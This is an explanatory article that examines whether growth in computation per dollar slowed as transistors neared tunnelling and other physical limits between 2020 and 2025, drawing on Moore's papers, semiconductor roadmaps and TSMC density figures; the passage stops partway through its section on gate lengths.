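# Did computation per dollar slow down when Moore's law neared its quantum limits in 2020 to 2025?

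## What does the doubling of computation per dollar mean, and how does it depend on Moore's law?

Computation per dollar, or price-performance, is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of computer hardware buys. For decades it doubled every one to three years, largely because transistors, the electrical switches inside a computer chip, shrank. As they got smaller, manufacturers could fit more of them on a piece of silicon without charging much more for it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on the most cost-effective chip doubles at a regular interval. People have long used the name for growth in computer speed too, though the law strictly concerns only the number of components.

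Many forecasters expected transistors to stop shrinking some time between about 2020 and 2025, when they would become so small that quantum effects would keep them from working properly as switches. Computation per dollar would then lose its main source of growth and double more slowly. This would delay the date when anyone could afford the hardware for whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its functions.

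Robert Colwell, a former office director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, named 2020 as the year Moore's law would end and "7 nm" as the last generation of chips, according to Built In's *What Is Moore's Law?*. The physical concern is tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. In the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, Ian Fisk, who co-directs a scientific computing centre, wrote that tunnelling would probably rule out features smaller than five nanometres (billionths of a metre), because electrons leak across such narrow gaps.

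Each step of this forecast could be right even if the next one is wrong. To see why, it helps to know what a transistor is and what Moore said about transistors.

### Transistors and process nodes

A transistor has a source and a drain, a channel between them, and an electrode called the gate on top of the channel. In the common type that the IBM researcher Tak Ning describes in *How does a logic gate in a microchip work?*, the source and drain are full of electrons and the channel is normally empty, so no current flows and the switch is off. A positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons into the channel, where they form a path from source to drain. This turns the switch on without any mechanical movement.

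The current sets a voltage elsewhere on the chip, high for 1 or low for 0, and that voltage can control the gates of other transistors. Designers chain transistors this way to make circuits that add, multiply and compare numbers.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28 nm or 2 nm. Until the mid-1990s, the number matched both the gate length, which is the distance along the channel that the gate controls, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Each new node typically made these features 30% smaller, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and about twice as many fitted in the same space.

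Node names later stopped matching the transistors' measurements, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore explained in *The Node Is Nonsense*. Transistors at the 130 nm node had gates only 70 nm long, because manufacturers were shrinking gates faster than everything else. At Intel's 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long. The gates of neighbouring transistors on a "5 nm" chip are 48 nm apart.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. Fisk's five-nanometre barrier refers to the width of physical features, and "2 nm" is not the width of anything on the chip, so these dates don't show that the industry has passed the barrier.

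### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's law was originally a claim about cost, which Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, though, so many of the finished chips are faulty that the cost per working component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, noted that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

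Moore's original evidence was thin. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965. Brooks also points out that components include parts such as resistors as well as transistors. Later versions of the law usually count only transistors.

Moore also predicted that by 1970 the design with the lowest cost per component would have about 1,000 components, each costing a tenth of what it did in 1965. That is twenty times as many components at a tenth of the price, so the whole chip would cost twice as much. The Chip History Center's *Moore's Law 101* gives a simpler version, in which the cost of the chip stays about the same and every doubling of the component count halves the cost of a component. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it links Moore's law to the price of computing. But it adds an assumption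 about the cost of making a chip, which can fail even while the component count keeps doubling.

Ten years later, at Intel, Moore revisited the growth and broke down its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant using up wasted space. Little of that space was left, so Moore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

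Moore's 1975 paper plotted the most complex chips on sale, whereas his 1965 article dealt with the chips that were cheapest per component. In the 1975 paper, finer lines account for only five of the sixteen doublings, so even in the early years Moore's law involved more than shrinking transistors.

Moore attributed the often-quoted figure of 18 months to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, in an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. House reasoned that transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous, so computer performance would double sooner than the number of transistors did.

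### Computation per dollar as a product

House was multiplying two kinds of progress. In six years, a doubling every two years gives 8 times as many transistors, while a doubling every 18 months gives 16 times the performance. The missing factor of two has to come from each transistor doing more. The same reasoning works for a dollar's worth of hardware:

computation per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per second per transistor

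This is true by definition, since the transistors cancel out. Its use is in showing where growth can come from.

Moore's law most directly affects transistors per dollar. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30% a year. A 20% fall lets a dollar buy 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many transistors, and a 30% fall about 1.43 times as many. That alone would double computation per dollar every two to three years, which accounts for much of the historical trend.

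But a smaller transistor is not necessarily a cheaper one. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, published the relevant identity in a roadmap report for fiscal 2004:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon ÷ number of transistors on that area

Suppose a new node doubles the number of transistors on each square centimetre. If processing that square centimetre costs the same as before, the cost per transistor halves. If it costs twice as much, the cost per transistor stays the same, and if it costs more than that, transistors become more expensive as they shrink. Kressel argued in *The end of Moore's Law?* that costs had begun to rise in this way, because patterning such small features takes special light sources, repeated exposures and extremely precise equipment. The price also includes the seller's profit margin, so transistors per dollar can change even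 when manufacturing hasn't changed.

Operations per second per transistor can rise because transistors switch more often or because designers find a way to do each operation with fewer of them. Switching speeds largely levelled off after about 2005, when smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power (the failure of Dennard scaling). Designers still had plenty of room to improve the circuits by using shorter numbers, which need less circuitry, and by devoting more of the chip to the arithmetic that customers wanted.

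NVIDIA, in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), estimated that its chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. It attributed a factor of only about 2.5 to better manufacturing processes, about 16 to shorter numbers, and about 12.5 to more complex instructions. These gains are per chip, not per dollar, and the estimate comes from the company that sells the chips. The factors also don't correspond exactly to those in the product above, since complex instructions need transistors to carry them out. Even so, they make it plausible that computation per dollar could keep growing with little help from cheaper transistors. If transistors per dollar stayed the same for six years while each transistor came to do four times as much computation, computation per dollar would still double twice.

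### Annual growth, doubling time and tenfold time

Some sources give growth as a percentage per year, some as a doubling time and some as a tenfold time, the number of years that a quantity takes to grow ten times. All three describe the same thing, provided that growth is steady. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

tenfold time = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) = 3.32 × doubling time

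where ln is the natural logarithm. For a worked example, take the estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Here *g* is 0.49 and ln 1.49 is about 0.399. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or 1.7 years, and the tenfold time is 2.303 ÷ 0.399, or 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also gives this rate as 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

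The tenfold time is the most useful of the three when a machine is still far too expensive. If its price has to fall a thousandfold, that will take three tenfold times. The tenfold time is 3.3 years if computation per dollar doubles every year, and about ten years if it doubles every three years.

These conversions give a smooth curve, but real prices do not follow one. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then very fast improvement as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A doubling time measured over two or three years therefore depends a good deal on when the period starts and ends.

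### What counts as an operation, and what counts as a dollar

The usual unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Precision is the number of bits that represent each number, such as 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact but lets the same chip do more operations per second.

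The doubling time can depend heavily on the precision of the numbers used. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal of graphics processors, or GPUs, the type of chip that now does most AI computing. Bergal found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers with an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. The 1.8-year figure partly reflects a change in what counts as an operation.

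For its 49% estimate, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as faster. By this measure, the average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, or roughly 88 billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

The computation in this measure is peak speed, taken from the manufacturers' specifications, which chips rarely reach. The speed a user gets depends on the software, how quickly the memory can supply data and the connections between chips, and it differs from one task to another. If peak speed improves faster than memory does, some users will see their actual speed improve much less than peak speed.

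Price can also be measured in different ways. Epoch AI's 49% figure uses the purchase price of the chip module, excluding the rest of the server and the electricity to run it. Another Epoch AI dataset uses one eighth of the cost of a complete server with eight GPUs. Purchase price alone misses gains in energy efficiency, which reduce electricity costs and so give more computation per dollar over a chip's life.

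Profit margins also affect computation per dollar. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Part of the gap exists because the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price is what customers pay Nvidia.

Checking the forecast therefore means answering four questions. Did transistors stop shrinking, measured by their real dimensions rather than by node names? Did they stop getting cheaper, which could have happened while they were still shrinking? Did growth in computation per dollar slow down, given that using each transistor better can also raise it? If it did, would that matter much for brain simulation, or is the main obstacle something other than hardware prices?

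## Which quantum effects limit the size of a transistor?

Very small transistors make poor switches for four main reasons. Electrons tunnel through the insulating layer beneath the gate, and from the source to the drain while the switch is off. The gate also loses control of a short channel, and a few atoms more or less can change how the device behaves. The loss of control comes from ordinary electric fields rather than quantum mechanics, but it sets in at similar sizes and adds to the leakage current from tunneling.

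Physicists have also worked out limits that would apply to any switch or computer, whatever its material. Writers sometimes call one of these "the quantum limit" too, although some of these limits are many decades away.

### The transistor as an energy barrier

In a switched-off transistor, an electron needs more energy to be in the channel than in the source or the drain, so the channel is a barrier, like a hill between two valleys. A positive gate voltage turns the transistor on by lowering this barrier. The barrier's height is usually measured in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through one volt.

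Heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier, however long the channel is. The chance of this is roughly exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts lets through about 9 electrons in a million. Raising the barrier by another 0.06 electronvolts cuts this thermal leakage tenfold.

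### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

For decades, the insulating layer between the gate and the channel was silicon dioxide. Manufacturers made it thinner in each generation because this gave the gate more control over the barrier. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, an appendix from the 1990s, gave 3 nm as the thickness that would avoid a tunnelling current. Even 1.5 to 2 nm might be acceptable, according to the appendix, because the leakage would still be small compared with a circuit's normal current.

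Manufacturers soon went thinner than that. Intel engineers wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that the layer had shrunk to five atoms, or about 1.3 nm, two generations before the company's latest processors at the time. Electrons were already passing straight through it and wasting power, and the engineers could not make it even a tenth of a nanometre thinner.

Intel reduced tunnelling by changing the insulator. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's permittivity (roughly, how well it passes on an electric field) divided by its thickness. Hafnium-based insulators have a much higher permittivity than silicon dioxide, so a thicker layer can give the gate the same control. Tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness, so even a slightly thicker layer reduces it greatly. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* reports that Intel presented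 the details of its 45 nm chips with hafnium in December 2007, and calls tunnelling through the old insulator a threat to Moore's law. The industry had therefore got around one quantum limit more than ten years before 2020.

### Tunnelling from source to drain

A better insulator does nothing to stop electrons from tunnelling along the channel itself. The standard approximation for the chance that an electron tunnels through a rectangular barrier is

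chance of tunnelling ≈ exp(−2*a*√(2*mE*)/*ħ*)

where *a* is the width of the barrier, here the length of the channel, *E* is its height above the electron's energy, and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The mass *m* is an effective mass, because an electron in a crystal responds to forces as if it were lighter or heavier than a free one. For electrons moving along a silicon channel it is about 0.2 of the free electron's mass. Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020), in *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel*, use 0.19, which gives these results for a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts:

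| Channel length | Chance of tunnelling | Chance of crossing by heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 nm | 2 in 10 trillion | 9 in a million |
| 7 nm | 4 in 100 million | 9 in a million |
| 5 nm | 5 in a million | 9 in a million |
| 3 nm | 1 in 1,500 | 9 in a million |

Shortening the channel by one nanometre multiplies tunnelling by about 11, so tunnelling goes from negligible to dominant within a few nanometres. In this model, it overtakes thermal leakage at a channel length of about 4.7 nm, close to the 5 nm that Fisk gave as the barrier.

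Raising the barrier reduces tunnelling less than it reduces thermal leakage, because the exponent in the tunnelling formula depends only on the square root of the barrier's height. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 electronvolts cuts thermal leakage by a factor of 48, but tunnelling through a 5 nm channel by a factor of only about 7.

The model's main fault is that it ignores the voltage on the drain, which pulls down the far end of the barrier. An electron then has to tunnel through only part of the channel's length. Strikha and colleagues treat the barrier as flat over a fraction *f* of the channel and sloping down to the drain over the rest. This multiplies the exponent in the tunnelling formula by

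*f* + (2/3)(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 + *eV*/*E*)

where *eV* is the energy an electron gains from the drain voltage *V*. With 0.7 volts on the drain and a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, tunnelling overtakes thermal leakage at about 9 nm if the flat part takes up 40% of the channel, and at about 17 nm if it takes up 10%. The 10% figure comes from simulations of channels longer than 30 nm, and it probably exaggerates tunnelling in much shorter ones.

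More detailed simulations fit the 9 nm figure better. Strikha and colleagues cite a study of silicon nanowire transistors in which almost all the leakage went over the barrier at a gate length of 12 nm. A little tunnelled through it at 10 nm, and a significant part did at 7 nm. At 5 nm, so much tunnelled through that changing the barrier's height no longer controlled the current.

A transistor may still be usable even when tunnelling is its main leak. In the late 1990s, Naveh and Likharev simulated transistors with a gate above and below a silicon channel 2 nm thick (*Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*). They calculated the electric field in two dimensions and included tunnelling both along the channel and through the gate insulator. When the channel was 8 nm long, tunnelling supplied most of the current with the gate voltage set to turn the device firmly off. The gate could still change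 the current by more than eight orders of magnitude with a 2.5 nm insulator, and by about six with a 1.5 nm one. They judged the first version good enough for memory and the second good enough for logic.

The limit also depends on the material. Quadrupling the electrons' effective mass doubles the exponent, so a channel half as long would leak no more than before. Berkeley Lab (2016) announced a transistor with a 1 nm gate and a channel of molybdenum disulfide, in which electrons are effectively heavier than in silicon. Sujay Desai, the study's lead author, said the industry had "long assumed" that gates below 5 nm wouldn't work. But the transistor was a laboratory device, and nobody had shown that manufacturers could put billions of them on a chip.

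### Loss of control over a short channel

In a long transistor, the gate alone sets the height of the barrier. In a short one, the electric fields of the source and drain reach far enough into the channel to lower the barrier. Leakage then depends on the drain voltage as well as the gate voltage, and both thermal leakage and tunnelling are worse than in the table above, which assumes that the barrier stays at 0.3 electronvolts.

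Engineers have dealt with this by making the channel thinner and putting the gate on more sides of it, which has lowered their estimates of the shortest workable channel. The National Academies appendix gave a minimum of about 100 nm for an ordinary transistor and 50 nm for one with a better pattern of impurities in the silicon. It projected 25 nm for a transistor with two gates, which nobody yet knew how to manufacture. The engineer James Meindl and two colleagues later estimated about 10 nm for a two-gate transistor with a channel 3 nm thick, SpaceNews reported.

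The industry eventually adopted designs of this kind, starting with the FinFET, in which the gate wraps over a channel shaped like an upright fin. Gate-all-around transistors followed, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, describes both as ways to increase the gate's control over the channel.

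Thinning the channel improves a transistor's off state, but it also causes quantum effects that reduce the current the transistor carries when on. *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet* (Mansoori, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers use gate-all-around transistors at the 2 to 3 nm nodes, and that the thinnest sheets made so far are three crystal cells thick, or about 1.6 nm. Squeezing electrons into so thin a layer changes the energies they can have and makes them collide more often with the crystal's vibrations, so they move less easily.

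It is unclear whether tunnelling or loss of gate control would first stop transistors from shrinking. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) called the question "still a debatable topic". The two are hard to separate in practice because a gate with weaker control leaves a lower barrier for electrons to tunnel through.

### A few atoms more or less

A chip has billions of transistors, and nearly all of them have to switch at about the same voltage. This gets harder when each transistor contains few atoms. Manufacturers traditionally added impurity atoms, called dopants, to the channel to set its electrical properties. A cube of silicon 10 nm on each side with 10¹⁹ dopants per cubic centimetre contains ten on average, but the number typically varies by about three by chance. To avoid this variation, manufacturers began leaving the channels of short transistors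 undoped.

The dimensions of the transistor vary too. In the tunnelling model above, a 5 nm channel that is two silicon atoms (0.52 nm) too short has three to four times as much tunnelling. Naveh and Likharev also found that the voltage at which their transistors switched on was rather sensitive to nanometre-scale differences in channel length.

Small changes in thickness also affect leakage. Mansoori and colleagues calculated a bandgap of 1.52 electronvolts for a silicon sheet three crystal cells thick and 1.40 for one four cells thick. The bandgap is the range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have, and changing it shifts the height of the barrier. A shift of 0.06 electronvolts is enough to change thermal leakage tenfold, so one extra layer of cells can noticeably change the leakage.

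These effects make a chip depend less on its average transistor's performance and more on its worst transistor's, so they may make the chip uneconomic before its typical transistor stops working, but they don't set a definite minimum size.

### The smallest switch that physics allows

In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues tried to find a limit that would hold for any material. They modeled a switch as a single electron with a barrier between two positions, representing 0 and 1. If the electron has an even chance of crossing the barrier by accident, you can no longer read the bit from its position. The chance of crossing a barrier of height *E* is exp(−*E*/*kT*), and setting this to one half gives the lowest possible barrier, *kT* ln 2, or about 0.017 electronvolts at room temperature. This is also the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase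 one bit.

The size then follows from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, which they write as Δ*x*Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*. An electron's position and momentum cannot both be definite, and the product of the two uncertainties is at least about *ħ*. An electron with energy *E* has momentum √(2*mE*), so

smallest size = *ħ* ÷ √(2*mkT* ln 2) ≈ 1.5 nm

They use the corresponding relation between energy and time for the speed:

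fastest switching time = *ħ* ÷ (*kT* ln 2) ≈ 0.04 picoseconds

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

The 1.5 nm figure is rough because it uses the mass of a free electron. Silicon's effective mass is 0.19 times that, which would make the figure about 3.3 nm. For the smallest size and the lowest barrier, the tunnelling formula gives the electron a chance of exp(−2), or about 14%, of tunnelling through, on top of its 50% chance of going over. As Zhirnov and colleagues point out, the barrier therefore has to be higher than *kT* ln 2. They found that the extra height becomes considerable once the barrier is less than about 5 nm wide.

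They then asked how much heat a chip full of these switches would produce. With one switch in every 1.5 nm square, a square centimetre holds about 4.7 × 10¹³ of them. If each one uses 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (which is *kT* ln 2) every 0.037 picoseconds, the power density is

4.7 × 10¹³ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ÷ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ s ≈ 3.7 million watts per square centimetre

The paper, which also accounts for tunnelling, gives 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, compared with its figure of roughly 6,000 for the surface of the sun. In *Nanoelectronic Scaling Tradeoffs*, a set of slides on the same work, Zhirnov wrote that the circuit "would vaporize when it is turned on". The best silicon cooling cited in the paper removed 790 watts per square centimetre, and the paper gives several hundred as achievable in practice.

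This is why they conclude that heat sets the limit before size does. Power density is the number of switches per square centimetre, times how often each one switches, times the energy each switching takes. With cooling of 400 watts per square centimetre and the lowest possible energy, a fully packed chip could switch about 3 billion times a second. That is a normal clock speed, but at that energy about half the results would be wrong. Zhirnov put the energy of a transistor with a 9 nm gate at 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 700 times the minimum, because it moves about 50 electrons over a much higher barrier. At that energy, the fully packed chip could switch only about 4 million times a second.

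A designer would therefore have to space the switches farther apart or run them more slowly. Refrigerating the chip would not help, because even an ideal refrigerator would use about 7 kilowatts to keep a 100-watt chip at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Zhirnov and colleagues inferred that no other switch that works by moving electrons, such as a carbon nanotube transistor, would go much beyond the limits of silicon.

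Their calculation assumes that every switch operates at once and at full speed, which doesn't happen on real chips. But the heat is about ten thousand times too great, so a fully packed chip would still be too hot under a more realistic assumption. A more serious objection is that the calculation may not apply to every kind of switch. In *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (2004), Lent, Liu and Timler studied cells that represent a bit by the arrangement of charge inside them, with no current flowing between cells. They wrote that molecular versions would be "notably smaller than 1.5 nm". In *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006), Lent's group also disputed that a switch must turn all of its barrier energy into heat each time it operates. However, their existing prototypes worked only at very low temperatures, and the objection has little bearing on conventional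 transistors.

### Limits far beyond the silicon transistor

James Powell used a much smaller length for his limit. Powell (2008), in *The Quantum Limit to Moore's Law*, started from the 45 nm transistors of 2008 and calculated when their size would reach the electron's Compton wavelength. This is Planck's constant divided by the electron's mass and the speed of light, or 0.00243 nm, and he treated it as the smallest region in which one can locate an electron. If the size halves every two years, the time needed is

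2 × log₂(45 ÷ 0.00243) = 28.4 years

which gives 2036. But transistors whose length halves every two years become four times as dense, not twice as dense. If density doubles every two years, as Moore's law is usually understood, the length halves every four years and the date moves to about 2065.

It is also hard to see how a chip could get near this size, because a silicon atom is 0.26 nm across, over a hundred times the Compton wavelength. On Powell's own schedule, transistors would have become smaller than an atom in about 2023. Powell was describing a future device that uses the spin of an electron as its switch, not an ordinary silicon transistor. He also reported that Moore had told him privately that other atomic limits would keep chips from approaching this one. The year 2036 is therefore the latest the trend could end, not a forecast of when it would.

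In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Lev Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli (2009) study a limit on speed that does not depend on size. They define an elementary step of computation as a change from one quantum state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. Earlier physicists had shown that such a step takes at least *h*/4*E* and at least *h*/4Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant, *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest level and Δ*E* is the spread of its energy. Levitin and Toffoli proved that a system can reach these bounds exactly only if *E* and Δ*E* are equal. Otherwise, it can get arbitrarily close to the longer of the two times but cannot reach it.

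A system with an energy of *kT* ln 2 needs at least about 0.06 picoseconds for each step, close to Zhirnov and colleagues' figure of 0.04 picoseconds. A system with more energy can be faster. At the 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules of the transistor with a 9 nm gate, the minimum is about 0.00008 picoseconds, which is far too short to limit a chip that runs at a few billion cycles a second.

Levitin estimated that Moore's law would take 75 to 80 years to reach this limit, according to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009). The article says that a perfect quantum computer would do ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) more operations per second for each unit of energy than the fastest processors of the time. If that means 10¹⁶ times as many, getting there takes 53 doublings, or one every 17 to 18 months. The estimate assumes that no other limit stops Moore's law first. The computer scientist Scott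 Aaronson told the same reporter that Moore's law probably wouldn't last more than another 20 years.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd derived an even more distant bound by applying the same speed limit to a one-kilogram computer that converts all its mass into energy for computing. Such a computer could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach that speed.

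### Which limits could matter between 2020 and 2025

Where the calculations above gave a date for a limit, the table below uses it. They gave no date for two of the limits on length, so those dates are estimated by assuming that gates kept shrinking by 30% every two or three years from the 26 nm of Intel's 2011 chips.

| Limit | Value | When the trend would reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnelling through a silicon dioxide gate insulator | about 1.3 nm thick | mid-2000s |
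| Tunnelling from source to drain in silicon | channel of about 5 to 10 nm | 2016 to 2025 |
| Smallest switch of Zhirnov and colleagues | 1.5 nm | 2027 to 2035 |
| Compton wavelength, used by Powell | 0.00243 nm | 2036, or about 2065 |
| Speed limit of Levitin and Toffoli | *h*/4*E* per step | 2084 to 2089 |
| One-kilogram computer of Lloyd | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second | about 2250 |

Only the limit set by source-to-drain tunnelling falls in or near 2020 to 2025. On the assumed trend, gates reach that limit, 5 nm, in 2020 if each generation takes two years and in 2025 if it takes three. The date also depends heavily on the starting point. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel scientists find wall for Moore's Law* (2003) put the limit at the same gate length, but expected gates that short by 2013 and so no smaller chips in 2015.

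Loss of gate control and variation between transistors become serious at about the same channel lengths, so a forecast should consider them together. Heat had become a constraint well before 2020. None of the three sets an exact minimum size, because a circuit that can tolerate more leakage can use shorter channels. For this reason, *Molecular Electronics* suggests that shrinking may end at many different sizes, depending on the use.

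Tunnelling limits how short a transistor's channel can be, but the whole transistor takes up much more room. Zhirnov and colleagues put its width at 10 to 15 times the channel length. If channels had to stay at 10 nm, each transistor would be 100 to 150 nm across, and manufacturers could keep fitting more of them on a chip by shrinking the contacts and the gaps between them.

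## Why was the limit expected between 2020 and 2025, and did transistors stop shrinking?

Forecasters got most of the dates between 2020 and 2025 by extending the industry's rate of shrinking to a size at which a transistor could not work. For the later forecasts, in 2015 and 2016, engineers asked how long further shrinking would be worth its cost. Gate length has fallen very little since the late 2010s. But the distance between transistors kept falling, so chipmakers kept fitting more of them into the same area, though much more slowly than before.

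### Where the dates came from

In January 2000, two Hewlett-Packard scientists used the number of electrons needed to operate a switch to estimate when transistors would reach their limit. Turning a transistor on or off then meant adding or removing about 1,000 electrons at its gate. They expected the number to fall to eight by 2010 and, if shrinking continued, to less than one by 2020. Another 125-fold drop after 2010 would leave 0.06 of an electron. Problems would start well before 2020, because with only eight electrons, a chance difference of two or three makes it hard to tell a 0 from a 1. They concluded that the industry had to develop switches that use quantum effects. They also thought the rising cost of factories might end Moore's law.

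In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) gave a similar date for a different reason. He predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be just a few atoms wide. This was early even on the trend of the time, since shrinking the 70 nm gates of 2001 by 30% every two years gives 2.8 nm in 2019, or about 11 silicon atoms. Kurzweil later moved the date to 2022 and attributed the new date to Intel.

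In the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), engineers from many companies set the industry's targets for the next 15 years. In 2009 they extended it to 2024, and their milestones for around 2020 included a gate length of 5.6 nm. Tunnelling from source to drain becomes dominant at roughly that length, so anyone who accepted both the plan and the physics would have expected trouble in about 2020. Many forecasts extended this same trend and so were not independent, which probably explains why they agree on the date.

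The engineers then gave up the plan. The 2013 edition of the roadmap still had gates getting shorter, but the 2015 edition had them stop in 2020, as Semiconductor Digest reported. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) describes simulations by a group at Purdue University that help to explain why. Below a channel length of 10 nm, tunnelling makes a transistor harder to turn off. Designers can hold the leakage down by raising the voltage at which the transistor turns on, but then fewer electrons gather in the channel when it is on, and the transistor carries less current. In the simulations, speed fell behind its earlier trend, particularly after 2018. A shorter gate would still have worked as a switch, but it would have brought too little benefit. (One passage of the same chapter nevertheless projects gates shorter than 10 nm for 2023 to 2030.)

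Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported the forecast that by 2021 making transistors smaller would no longer be economical. It added that manufacturers could probably keep raising the density by layering transistors vertically. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) also mentioned layering, but described Moore's law as "grinding to a halt". An end to shrinking did not imply an end to Moore's law, because the roadmap's engineers expected the number of components on a chip to keep growing.

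The ITRS ended with the 2015 edition, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it. The IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016) projected that "ground rules", the smallest dimensions and spacings a designer may use, would stop shrinking around 2024. Gate length would level off at about 12 nm, because the gate would lose control of a shorter channel. Gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, would level off at 24 nm, because the metal contact between two gates needs about 11 nm.

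A 12 nm gate and an 11 nm contact leave only 1 nm for the two insulating spacers that separate the contact from the gates on either side, which is hardly enough for a transistor lying flat. But the IRDS engineers planned to stand transistors on end from about 2021, so that the gate's length would run vertically and take up no room on the surface.

Four years later, IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) moved the date to around 2028, with no room for further shrinking in two dimensions after 2031. It kept the 12 nm gate but raised the smallest gate pitch from 24 to 38 nm, including 14 nm for the contact. The end of shrinking was now four years further away but would come at a much larger pitch, so the delay did not mean that shrinking was going better than the engineers had thought.

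### The record from 7 nm to 2 nm

The table below follows TSMC because it has put all four nodes into volume production. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in the finest layer of wiring. The pitches for 7, 5 and 3 nm come from TSMC's conference papers and from analysts who examined its chips, and the ranges reflect different versions of a node or disagreements between analysts. The 2 nm pitches are projections for the industry's 2 nm node from Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, a set of slides from the Belgian research centre imec. The density gains are TSMC's own figures.

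| Node | Volume production | Gate pitch | Finest metal pitch | Density gain over the previous node | Area of a memory cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 54–57 nm | 40 nm | 1.6 times | 0.027 µm² |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 48–51 nm | 28–30 nm | 1.8 times | 0.021 µm² |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 45–48 nm | 23 nm | 1.6 times | 0.021 µm² |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 42–45 nm (projected) | 20–22 nm (projected) | 1.15 times | – |

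The density gain and memory cell for 3 nm are those of N3E, a later version from 2023 that TSMC uses as the baseline for 2 nm. The gain of 1.15 is for a chip that combines logic, memory and analog circuits, so logic alone gained somewhat more.

From 7 nm to 2 nm, TSMC's density rose by a factor of about 3.3 (1.8 × 1.6 × 1.15) in roughly seven and a half years. That is a doubling every 4.3 years, whereas doubling every two years would have given a factor of 13. Most of the slowdown came after 2020. Density rose by a factor of 1.8 in the two years from 7 to 5 nm, and the next factor of 1.8 took more than five years. These figures are TSMC's claims about its own products and cover only three steps, but the slowdown is too large to come from rounding or the choice of dates.

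Gate length is harder to track because manufacturers seldom publish it for their newest nodes. Intel's gate length fell from 26 nm in 2011 to 20 nm at its 14 nm node in 2014, and then to 18 nm at its 10 nm node, which is about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm node.

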